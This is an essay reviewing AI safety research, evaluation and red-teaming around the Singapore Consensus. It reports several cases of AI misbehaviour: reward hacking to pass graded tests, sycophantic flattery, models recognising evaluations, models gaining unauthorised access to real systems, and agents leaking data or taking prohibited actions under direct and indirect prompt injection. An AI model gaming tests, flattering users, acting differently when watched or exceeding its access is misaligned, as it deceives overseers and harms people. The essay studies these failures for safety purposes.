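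The Consensus draws on techniques from nuclear safety and aviation to assess the risk of events that have never occurred. AI developers do not yet use these techniques widely. In scenario analysis, experts work through several possible futures. A bow-tie diagram shows the causes of an accident on one side and its consequences on the other, with the barriers against each. An event tree starts from a single event and follows each way it could unfold, with a probability at every branch.

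An invented example shows how an event tree connects tests to thresholds. Suppose criminals make 20 serious attempts a year to use a model to attack a hospital network. The model helps in 20% of attempts. When it helps, the developer's monitoring misses the misuse 30% of the time. When monitoring misses it, the hospital's defences fail 10% of the time.

| Outcome | Calculation | Expected number a year |
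|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 20 × 0.8 | 16 |
| Model helps, monitoring stops the misuse | 20 × 0.2 × 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Monitoring misses it, hospital defences hold | 20 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 | 1.08 |
| Attack succeeds | 20 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.12 |

The last line amounts to about one successful attack every eight years. If each attack would cost $50 million, the expected loss is $6 million a year. Suppose the threshold is one successful attack every 20 years, or 0.05 a year. The model exceeds it, so the developer must act. Improving the monitoring until it misses only 10% of misuse would lower the rate to 0.04 a year, just under the threshold.

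The calculation is simple, but its inputs are hard to estimate. Suppose the evaluators measured the 20% figure with a limited set of tricks, and determined criminals can get the model's help 60% of the time. The expected number then goes back up to 0.12, even with the better monitoring. Nuclear engineers can estimate the probabilities of many branches from decades of records on how often valves and pumps fail. AI developers have few such records, and models and attackers both change within months. An event tree may still be worth drawing, because people have to state which safeguard they are relying on and how well they think it works.

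Some of the branches depend on organisations rather than models, which the Consensus covers under **system safety**. If a developer notices alarming behaviour, the risk depends partly on whether anyone tells senior managers and whether they respond. A system safety assessment examines whether the whole system would still work if a person made a mistake, an insider turned hostile or one component failed. For example, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed that one of the company's classifiers, the automated filters that screen for misuse, had a gap in coverage that went unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic then raised its past assessment of chemical and biological risk. Testing the model alone would not have exposed the gap. An audit of the organisation might have, but such audits were still uncommon according to the 2026 edition.

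### Access for outside evaluators

Developers have an interest in finding their own models safe, so the Consensus also calls for infrastructure that lets outsiders test them. Ideally, the evaluation would be double-blind, meaning that the evaluator cannot directly access the model's parameters and the developer cannot see which tests the evaluator runs. Restricting access to the parameters protects the developer's intellectual property and makes the model harder to steal, while hiding the tests stops the developer from training the model to pass them.

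An evaluator could test a developer's model on a secure computer that neither side fully controls. The developer loads the model in encrypted form, the evaluator loads the tests, and the machine releases only the results that both sides have agreed to release. The Consensus treats such methods as feasible. The main obstacles it lists are the engineering work and deciding how much access each kind of evaluation needs. For example, an evaluator who wants to adjust a model's internal workings to bring out a hidden capability needs more than the ability to send it questions.

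Companies gave outsiders more access in 2026, although these arrangements were not double-blind. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR reported that, with stated exceptions, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was a deeper study of one company and drew on extensive private data. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that could speed up other developers. Readers could therefore check only part of METR's reasoning. METR published a table of what it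 could and could not discuss.

Evaluation infrastructure also has to contain the model being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. In all four, the model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth only after it began assembling records for METR and noticed a set that the scan had missed, so outside scrutiny helped before METR had read anything. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

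### Evaluation awareness

Clever infrastructure cannot help much if the model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. The model might behave well in the test and badly elsewhere, and evaluators could not tell this from good results alone. The Consensus does not list this problem, now known as **evaluation awareness**, among its seven topics, although its concern with test-taking artefacts comes close. By 2026 evaluation awareness was one of the main obstacles to measuring propensities.

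The clearest example comes from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. It received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026, less than two weeks before the model's release. In preliminary tests it found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take a long time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. A summary that Apollo co-wrote for Anthropic's system card states that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

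UK AISI spent three working days testing an early version of the same model for signs that it would sabotage safety research, and found none. It also measured evaluation awareness in two ways, and the results conflicted.

| UK AISI measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated, unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks out the evaluation from two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
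| Recognises a single conversation as an evaluation | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned much less often than the two earlier models that it was being tested, but it was better at detecting tests when asked. (Guessing which of two conversations was the test would be right 50% of the time.) How often a model mentions being tested is therefore a poor measure of how often it knows. Apollo observed frequent remarks about testing, which doesn't contradict the 2.3% because the two organisations used different tests, but does suggest that the rate depends heavily on the scenario.

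This does not show that Opus 4.6 was hiding anything, since a model that recognizes a test may still behave as it would outside one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gave the point moderate weight. It accepted that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement with Anthropic was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the company's assessment of the model's alignment.

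Researchers can remove clues that a scenario is a test, or suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes, as Anthropic tried with Opus 4.6. They can also vary what the model believes. After the Mythos 5 incident, UK AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. It reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that this did not lower the rate of attacks, which is evidence against the explanation that the model attacked only because it thought nothing was real. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Their improvement may therefore be partly a response to the test, and these results don't show how much of it is genuine.

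### Loss of control

Evaluation awareness most hinders the assessment of the last of the seven topics, **loss of control**, in which AI operates outside human control with no clear way to regain it. People might hand over control gradually, or a system might undermine the measures meant to contain it. The Consensus proposes to assess the capabilities a system would need, such as evading oversight, persuading people, acquiring money and computing power, and conducting AI research, along with its propensity to use them against its developer's wishes. The 2025 edition judged that these capabilities were growing but insufficient for a loss of control, and the 2026 edition repeats that judgement.

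Researchers have since tested some of the components separately, including whether models can copy themselves to other machines and whether they resist being shut down. Assessors can now use measurements as well as opinions. These measurements are still far from enough to estimate the overall risk, because a model might have several of the components but be unable to combine them against people trying to stop it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes the science of loss-of-control risk as nascent at best. Cotra argues that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game the benchmarks.

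Anthropic's August 2026 report is among the most detailed attempts to make the case anyway. Rather like a safety case, it supports its conclusion with a series of claims: that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that known misalignment should do little harm, that undetected misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of what remained. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. One limitation it listed was that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

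METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

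An argument that relies on limited capabilities is sound while models' capabilities remain limited, but it weakens as models become more capable. It also depends on measuring capabilities well, which METR reported in November was getting harder. Arguments from alignment and safeguards would need to replace it, and Jurkovic and colleagues found those less convincing.

Their review was fairly light. It relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one, and based on these, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

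## The 2025 agenda on specifying and building trustworthy systems

Evaluators can tell that a system is misbehaving only if someone has decided how it should behave. The Consensus's section on development therefore starts with specification and validation, then turns to ways of building a system that meets the specification.

Developers can describe much of what they want from a chatbot in plain English, but training also needs a numerical score, the **reward**. Developers score the model's answers and adjust the model so that higher-scoring answers become more likely. **Reward hacking** happens when a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. In one case that the Consensus cites, a model looked for weaknesses in how its programming work was graded, wrote "let's hack", and passed the tests without solving the problems. The Consensus compares this to King Midas, whose wish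 that everything he touched would turn to gold was granted literally.

### A chatbot that learns to agree

Reward hacking does not require a model to plan anything. Take a chatbot whose users have already stated an opinion when they ask for its view. The users are right in 70% of conversations and wrong in 30%. They give a thumbs-up to 90% of answers that agree with them, but to only 50% of answers that correct them. A chatbot that agrees when the user is right and corrects them when they are wrong earns an approval rate of

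0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

A chatbot that always agrees earns 0.90. If approval is the whole reward, training favours it, although it endorses a mistake in 30% of conversations.

The obvious remedy is to reward accuracy as well. Suppose accuracy has weight *w* and approval has weight 1 − *w*. The two chatbots differ only when the user is wrong. In those conversations, correcting the user earns *w* + 0.5(1 − *w*) on average, and agreeing earns 0.9(1 − *w*). Correcting earns more if *w* is above about 29%, so training favours honesty when the weight on accuracy is 30% and flattery when it is 25%. Real training is messier and more gradual, but a small change in the reward weights can still change a model's behaviour a good deal.

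Something similar happened to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, with an update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025, the day before the Singapore meeting. The updated model was sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a single-minded pursuit of human approval. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It did not estimate how much each change contributed.

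OpenAI's published specification for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but the reward did not match it, and the company's checks missed the mismatch. None of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. A small trial showed that users liked the new version, but this was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later called that the wrong decision.

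By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is a better measure than a quick thumbs-up, though people may be satisfied for months with a chatbot that flatters them. OpenAI later committed to adding tests for sycophancy and blocking launches over behaviour problems, which addresses the failure more directly.

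Researchers have since made some progress on the training itself. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had devised training methods that reduced ten kinds of alignment failure, including sycophancy, while preserving the model's capabilities. The best method beat ideas from experienced human researchers and worked on a model 4.5 times larger. But Anthropic did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks. This gap matters because a later round of training made GPT-4o more sycophantic.

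### Learning what people want

**Assistance games** are one alternative to writing a complete goal in advance. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a human and an AI share the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The AI has to work this out from what the human says and does, so it has a reason to ask questions and accept correction.

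For example, suppose an assistant is 80% sure that its user wants some old files deleted. Deleting them gains 10 points if the user wants it and loses 20 if not. Asking first loses 1 point because it takes the user's time.

- Delete at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4
- Ask first: 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7

The assistant asks because it is uncertain. If it were 99% sure, deleting at once would be worth 9.7 points and asking 8.9, so it would delete without asking. An assistant that is confident but mistaken therefore has no reason to ask.

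The method also depends on assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects their wishes. An assistant that assumed people approve only of what is good for them would conclude from thumbs-up ratings on flattering answers that flattery is good for them. Dalrymple and colleagues note that most sources of data cannot single out one set of preferences, even in unlimited quantities, so more data would not necessarily help.

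Existing approaches also tend to assume that a person's preferences are fixed and consistent. Suppose a woman tells her AI assistant on Monday to block gambling sites, and on Friday tells it to unblock them. Both requests are clear, but the assistant still has to decide which to follow. Obeying the latest one defeats the purpose of the block, while refusing overrides an adult who may have changed her mind. The Consensus calls for systems that adapt as preferences change, and for ways to help people examine and revise their preferences.

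Conflict between people's preferences is a separate problem that remains even when those preferences are stable and known. For example, three equal groups of users might disagree about how to rank three possible rules for a chatbot.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Users' preferences can conflict in such a way that, whichever rule a developer picks, a majority would rather have another one. For example, two-thirds of users may prefer rule A to rule B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. The Consensus describes this kind of disagreement as fundamentally unsolvable, but points out that people accept procedures for managing it, such as voting. It suggests drawing on social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision.

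A solution to one problem may not help much with the other. The woman can settle her conflict by thinking it over, because both wishes are hers, but no user has that authority over the other groups. The groups can vote on what to do, but it would be odd to let her Monday self outvote her Friday self.

Even a rule that everyone accepts can be hard to apply. Some laboratory protocols are useful for both medicine and weapons, and a user can split a harmful project into steps that each look harmless. Developers therefore have a reason to limit the knowledge stored in a model as well as the requests it will carry out.

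### Attacks and tampering

Adversarial training is the main way to make a model resist deliberate attacks. Researchers look for inputs that make the model misbehave, train it to respond properly to them, and then look for new ones. The Consensus acknowledges that people still routinely get past the safeguards of modern systems. Training works best against attacks similar to those the researchers found, so a single new kind of attack can be enough to get through.

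Open-weight models have a further weakness because anyone who downloads one can retrain it. In 2025, the Consensus reported that people could often undo the best protections against such tampering by fine-tuning a model on harmful data for only dozens of steps, each a small update to its parameters. This is probably because safety training mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge without removing it. The Consensus suggested changing pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. It warned that this would be difficult because the datasets are enormous and multilingual, filters make mistakes, and removing text can lower the quality of what remains.

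Three months later, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance*. Casper had been one of the Consensus's writing coordinators. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. They used the full dataset for one model and removed text related to biological threats for the others.

The researchers built a two-stage filter. The first stage searched for keywords that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on risky biology. Documents containing at least two of the keywords went to the second stage, a small classifier that checked whether the content was relevant. More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so the filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training. For the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged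 by the keyword list. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 4.96% of the documents there.

The researchers could not safely test for weapons expertise, so they used a public quiz on related but fairly harmless knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on this quiz, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a harder version in which the model did not see the choices side by side. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on the harder version, and the researchers saw no loss in these models' unrelated abilities.

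They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. For comparison, they also attacked models protected by circuit breaking, which is applied after pretraining and scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

| Attack | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on text about biological threats | Substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
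| Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text | No recovery of the knowledge | Quickly stops working |
| Putting the relevant passage in the prompt | Fails | Resists |
| Fine-tuning and supplying the passage | Fails | Fails |

Filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the existing methods. The 2025 warning about "dozens of steps" still applies to safeguards that developers add after pretraining, but no longer to every safeguard. The two methods also covered some of each other's weaknesses, which is the aim of defence in depth, although no combination withstood the last attack in the table.

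O'Brien and colleagues caution that 10,000 steps is limited protection, because the whole attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power. The quiz and its associated dataset reportedly cost over $200,000 to make, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble. The difficulty of getting data might stop an amateur but not a government. Their models were also small, had no training as chatbots, and answered only short questions, so the experiment does not show how well filtering works on the most capable models.

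The same experiments tested a version of another proposal in the Consensus, which is to teach models false but harmless information about dangerous topics. O'Brien and colleagues mixed documents containing such information into the training data and found no compelling evidence that this worked better than filtering alone. Fine-tuning the filtered models on these documents often raised their scores on biology tests. The team suspected that the documents had made the models better at guessing, so the results are evidence against their version of the proposal more than against the proposal itself.

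Researchers at Anthropic have worked on a related approach, which concentrates dangerous knowledge in a subset of a model's parameters so that developers can easily remove it after training. The 2026 edition has a separate subsection on the safety of open-weight models.

### Data that looks harmless

Filtering training data seems to work much better against some dangers than others. The Consensus reported mixed evidence on whether harmful training data makes a model less safe, and *Deep Ignorance* offers a possible explanation. Precise scientific facts appear in relatively few documents, so removing those documents can keep a model from learning them. But rudeness and a willingness to help with a crime don't require rare knowledge. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones, perhaps because they had learned less about what to avoid.

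A model can also acquire a bad propensity from training data on a different subject. Researchers found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as **emergent misalignment**. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) later reported the effect under a wider range of training conditions.

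A filter that looks for dangerous topics, like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, would probably remove little from a collection of insecure code. Someone who wanted to misalign a model could exploit this by choosing training data on subjects the filter ignores.

### Copying, honesty and editing

**Distillation** means training one model to imitate another, usually so that a smaller model can do the same work with less computing power. A rival or criminal can use it without permission to copy a closed model's abilities, because customers see the model's answers even if its parameters are secret. They can also practise attacks on the copy before using them on the original. This copying is hard to prevent because the clear, detailed answers that help customers are also useful for training a copy. The Consensus suggests detecting suspicious patterns of use, or choosing the model's words so that its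 answers are less useful for training. It reports that no current method prevents unwanted distillation at scale without a major loss of performance.

The Consensus distinguishes honesty from accuracy. A system is dishonest if it states something it assesses to be false, and merely incompetent if it states a falsehood it assesses to be true. For example, a system is dishonest if it says Sydney is the capital of Australia while assessing that the capital is Canberra.

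| Internal assessment | Answer | Honest? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Yes | Yes |
| Canberra | Sydney | No | No |
| Sydney | Sydney | Yes | No |
| Sydney | Canberra | No | Yes |

Better training data and a requirement to cite sources can improve accuracy, and anyone can check the result in an atlas. Honesty is harder to check because researchers also need to know what the model assesses to be true. Sometimes they can find this by examining its internal workings. The Consensus concludes that honesty has no workable definition when they cannot. A test that checks answers only against the facts would not distinguish between the models in the second and third rows, although the first needs to stop deceiving people and the other needs correct information about geography.

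**Model editing** is meant to make a specific change to a model, such as correcting one false belief, without the broader effects of retraining. The Consensus suggests that it might also reduce false statements or sycophancy, but describes current tools as limited in effectiveness and not very competitive with other methods. Sycophancy looks particularly hard to edit out because, unlike a single false belief, it can affect answers on any subject.

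### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

These methods all try to make a capable system behave well. The Consensus also considers building systems without some of the abilities that would make them hard to control. It describes artificial general intelligence as the combination of autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope), and intelligence (competence at a task).

AI systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence are the hardest to align or control, so The Singapore Consensus proposes research on removing or limiting each property. Systems with only one or two of them are easier to manage. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one narrow domain but has no autonomy. A robotic lawnmower is autonomous but neither general nor especially intelligent. A future car that drove better than any human would be autonomous and intelligent,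 but according to the paper it would pose a negligible risk of loss of control because it could do little except drive.

| Proposal | How it might work | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with little agency | Train a system to answer questions without pursuing plans of its own | Delegation: a person has to carry out or approve each step |
| Systems limited to a domain | Remove knowledge of other subjects, or distil one subject into a separate model | Breadth, including legitimate work close to the excluded subjects |
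| Systems with bounded ability | Limit how well the system performs | The best results on hard problems, such as designing a new drug |

Low agency may be the hardest limit to maintain. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* calls tool-only AI an unstable proposal, because a few lines of code can turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and passing the answer to a robot. The limit would have to cover how people use the system as well as how developers train it. Low agency also conflicts with what companies want to sell, since the Consensus notes that more powerful agents are a core focus of AI developers.

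*Deep Ignorance* is the most practical example so far of limiting a model's domain. Filtering information about dangerous viruses out of the training data also makes the model less useful to someone developing a vaccine. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for closed models, in which the provider could give trusted users' models access to a database of the missing information. This relies on a weakness they found in filtering, which is that a filtered model can still use information in its prompt.

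Bounding a model's abilities depends on measuring them, which is getting harder as models score near the maximum on the available tests. The Consensus covers bounding in a single sentence that cites no research and barely outlines a plan.

The scheme as a whole is much better suited to addressing loss of control than misuse. A program that only designed toxins would lack autonomy and generality, and its owner could easily switch it off, but it could still be very dangerous if the owner were a terrorist.

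### Guaranteed safety by design

The most ambitious proposal is to build systems with a guarantee, either a proof that they meet their specification or a limit on the probability that they violate it. The Consensus draws here on work by Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, who are three members of the Consensus's planning committee. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification in every situation the world model allows.

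For a robot that carries boxes around a warehouse, the world model describes how fast the robot can brake and how far a person can move in a second. The specification is that a moving robot must never touch a person. The verifier looks for a proof that the robot's controller obeys this rule. The world model can include everything a worker might do instead of predicting what each worker will do, and the proof must then cover every possibility. But the world model, the specification and the verifier each rest on an assumption.

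| Part | Assumption behind the guarantee | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| World model | It covers every effect that matters | A worker falls from a ladder faster than the model allows |
| Specification | It captures what people mean by harm | The robot touches nobody but blocks a fire exit |
| Verifier | It is correct, and it checked the system now in use | Someone updates the controller after the proof |

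Dalrymple and colleagues show how an imperfect world model weakens a guarantee. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in the real world over *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. Suppose the error is at most 0.1% per step. Over 1,000 steps the guarantee is then

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

A 99% guarantee would require an error of no more than about one in 100,000 per step. The proof is flawless in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from the world model.

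*Formal Verification is Overrated* raises two doubts about applying this to frontier models. One is that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully, and frontier models are much larger. This objection is strongest against proofs about the model itself. Dalrymple and colleagues would also allow developers to verify only the model's output, without explaining the model. If an AI writes a program and a proof that the program works, a small, trusted checker can examine the proof without anyone understanding the AI.

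The other doubt, which I find harder to answer, is about the world model. According to the talk, the approach moves the problem instead of solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. The talk criticises a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove their products safe for humans, because such a proof would require far more biology than anyone knows. It is similarly hard to prove that a chatbot's advice is safe, because whether it does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next.

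*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) makes the argument more formally. Even a complete specification of the real world would be another model with its own gap. Better models and real-world tests can narrow the gap but never certify that it is closed. In one of the paper's examples, a configuration error left a test environment less isolated than its designers assumed. The same kind of mistake allowed Claude models to reach other organisations' real systems.

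Making the world model more accurate on average may not be enough either. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviewed 163 works and concluded that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors at any stage from observation to planning can lead to unsafe decisions. Even a rare error is serious if it makes a dangerous plan look best.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated much of this. They argue that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because a guarantee has to cover every plan a dangerous AI might try, while the AI needs only one that works. People may also be unable to read the AI's own world model. Researchers have made some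 progress on learning better models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research in which systems learned world models with measurable error. That would help supply the ε in the calculation, at least in settings similar to those where researchers measured it.

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that a system cannot be safe, trusted and generally intelligent all at once, under strict definitions of those terms. The paper defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and general intelligence as always matching or exceeding human capability. The proof does not rule out a system that is usually right and rarely does harm.

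The largest practical test, the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has changed direction. ARIA set it up to show that frontier AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that the agency had dropped plans to fund specialised AI for the task because it expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon. The programme's director, Ammann, explains in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that £18 million went to verification tools instead, and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

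The programme now concentrates on software, starting with cybersecurity. Proofs are more promising here because a program's surroundings are easier to describe than a human body or an economy. In an earlier American programme, verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a piloted helicopter. ARIA's leading candidate for a demonstration in late 2025 was a verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids. Such a firewall would help protect society from capable AI but would not guarantee that the AI itself behaves well.

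Proofs may also help with reward hacking. A model that earns its reward by passing tests can write code that works only on those tests, whereas a proof has to cover every case the specification describes. But Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and the assumptions around them. If a specification leaves something out, a model can satisfy it and still do the wrong thing, so people will have to read it closely enough to notice the omission.

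## The 2025 agenda on verifying that systems behave as specified

The Consensus lists several ways to gather evidence on whether a system meets its specification. Robustness testing exposes the system to unfamiliar and hostile inputs. Formal and quantitative verification proves or calculates limits on what it can do. Interpretability research examines why it behaves as it does, and experiments on deliberately faulty models test whether the other methods work. Outsiders often have too little access to use these methods fully.

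### What a clean test record shows

Take the pharmacy chatbot again, whose specification forbids it to suggest more than the maximum dose on the packet. Testers ask it 3,000 questions, chosen independently and at random from those that customers ask, and it never breaks the rule. If it broke the rule on 0.1% of questions, the chance of such a clean record would be

0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

The testers can therefore be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. At that confidence level, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions asked without a failure, so lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million questions.

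This result applies to customers who resemble the ones in the sample. Suppose one question in a million makes the chatbot recommend an overdose. A random sample of 3,000 has only about a 0.3% chance of including such a question. But someone who wants a dangerous answer can keep rewording the request until one version works, then reuse it or post it online. The chatbot would then fail nearly every time someone used that wording, even though it still failed only once in a million questions from ordinary customers.

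**Red-teaming** is a search for such inputs. The Consensus sorts attacks by how much access they need. Black-box attacks use only the model's inputs, grey-box attacks use the interface a developer offers to programmers, and white-box attacks use the model's internal parameters. A model that also accepts images, audio or video gives attackers more kinds of input to exploit.

Testing gives only a lower bound on a system's worst behaviour. A successful attack proves that a failure exists, but a red team that finds nothing has shown only that those people couldn't find a failure with the time and access they had.

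A system can also fail without an attacker when its surroundings change. The Consensus gives the example of a self-driving car that learned to drive safely among human drivers but may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, which behave differently. It predicts that such failures will become more prominent as AI agents spread. They are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, so it recommends combining theory, simulation and field tests.

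### A competition with 1.8 million attacks

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for a share of $171,800 in prizes by trying to make AI agents break their own rules. The competition ended 20 days before the Singapore meeting. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes it as the largest public red-teaming competition up to that time. The agents ran on 22 models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and contestants did not know which model they were attacking.

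The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with a simulated set of tools, a forbidden behaviour and criteria for success. In one, an assistant with access to medical records must not show a user another patient's file. An AI judge gave quick verdicts, and experts from the British and American safety institutes reviewed appeals.

Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. They repeatedly got every model to produce every behaviour the contest targeted. The table gives success rates as a percentage of sessions. In direct attacks, contestants talk to the agent, while in indirect attacks they plant instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email.

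| Violation | Direct | Indirect | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Adopting goals that conflict with its rules | 7.0% | Not tested | 7.0% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Taking prohibited actions | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

About 3.4% of individual attempts succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 3.4% chance, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and people who learn from their failures may do better.

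Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the strongest attacks and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. With one try per behaviour, the attacks produced 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model. After ten tries, they produced close to 100% for most models. These rates measure how well proven attacks carry over to other models, and an attacker starting without them would probably do worse.

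Attacks that beat the more resistant models usually worked on the weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. This is a problem for defence in depth, because if a company uses one model to supervise a closely related one, the same attack may defeat both.

More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. GPT-4.5 was about ten times larger than GPT-4o but not proportionally more resistant. Extra time to reason made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more resistant and hardly helped o3-mini.

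Developers have since replaced these models, so the percentages no longer describe current products. But according to the 2026 edition, human experts and automated attacks can still consistently get frontier models to misbehave, for example by helping to plan crimes.

### What a proof can add

The Consensus describes formal verification as giving a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions". A proof covers every input that its assumptions allow, including the one an attacker would choose, but the guarantee applies only when those assumptions hold.

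Nobody can currently prove that a large language model will keep to the pharmacy rule. An engineer could instead put a small program between the chatbot and the customer to read the number of milligrams in each answer and block anything above the maximum. The engineer could feasibly prove that this program never lets through a number above the limit, whatever the customer asks. But the proof assumes that the chatbot states doses in milligrams. If the chatbot writes "take another tablet if the pain continues", the program finds no number to block, and the customer may take an overdose even though the proof is correct.

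The Singapore Consensus suggests proving properties of code that an AI has written, of the ordinary software around a model, and of the measures that contain it. Quantitative methods would go further by putting a limit on the probability of failure, as engineers do for jet engines and nuclear reactors. Both editions acknowledge that current methods cannot provide strong assurances about how frontier systems behave.

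One way around this is to extract an algorithm that a model has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which engineers can then verify. The Consensus compares the model to a physicist who could write a program for her method of steering a rocket but not for how she recognises her mother. Some of a model's abilities probably could not be rewritten this way, so the verified program would be less capable than the original. The Consensus also proposes building systems from small verified components, starting with the hardware. Each proof would then depend on the lower-level components behaving as specified, and engineers would have to check every connection between components.

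### Looking inside the model

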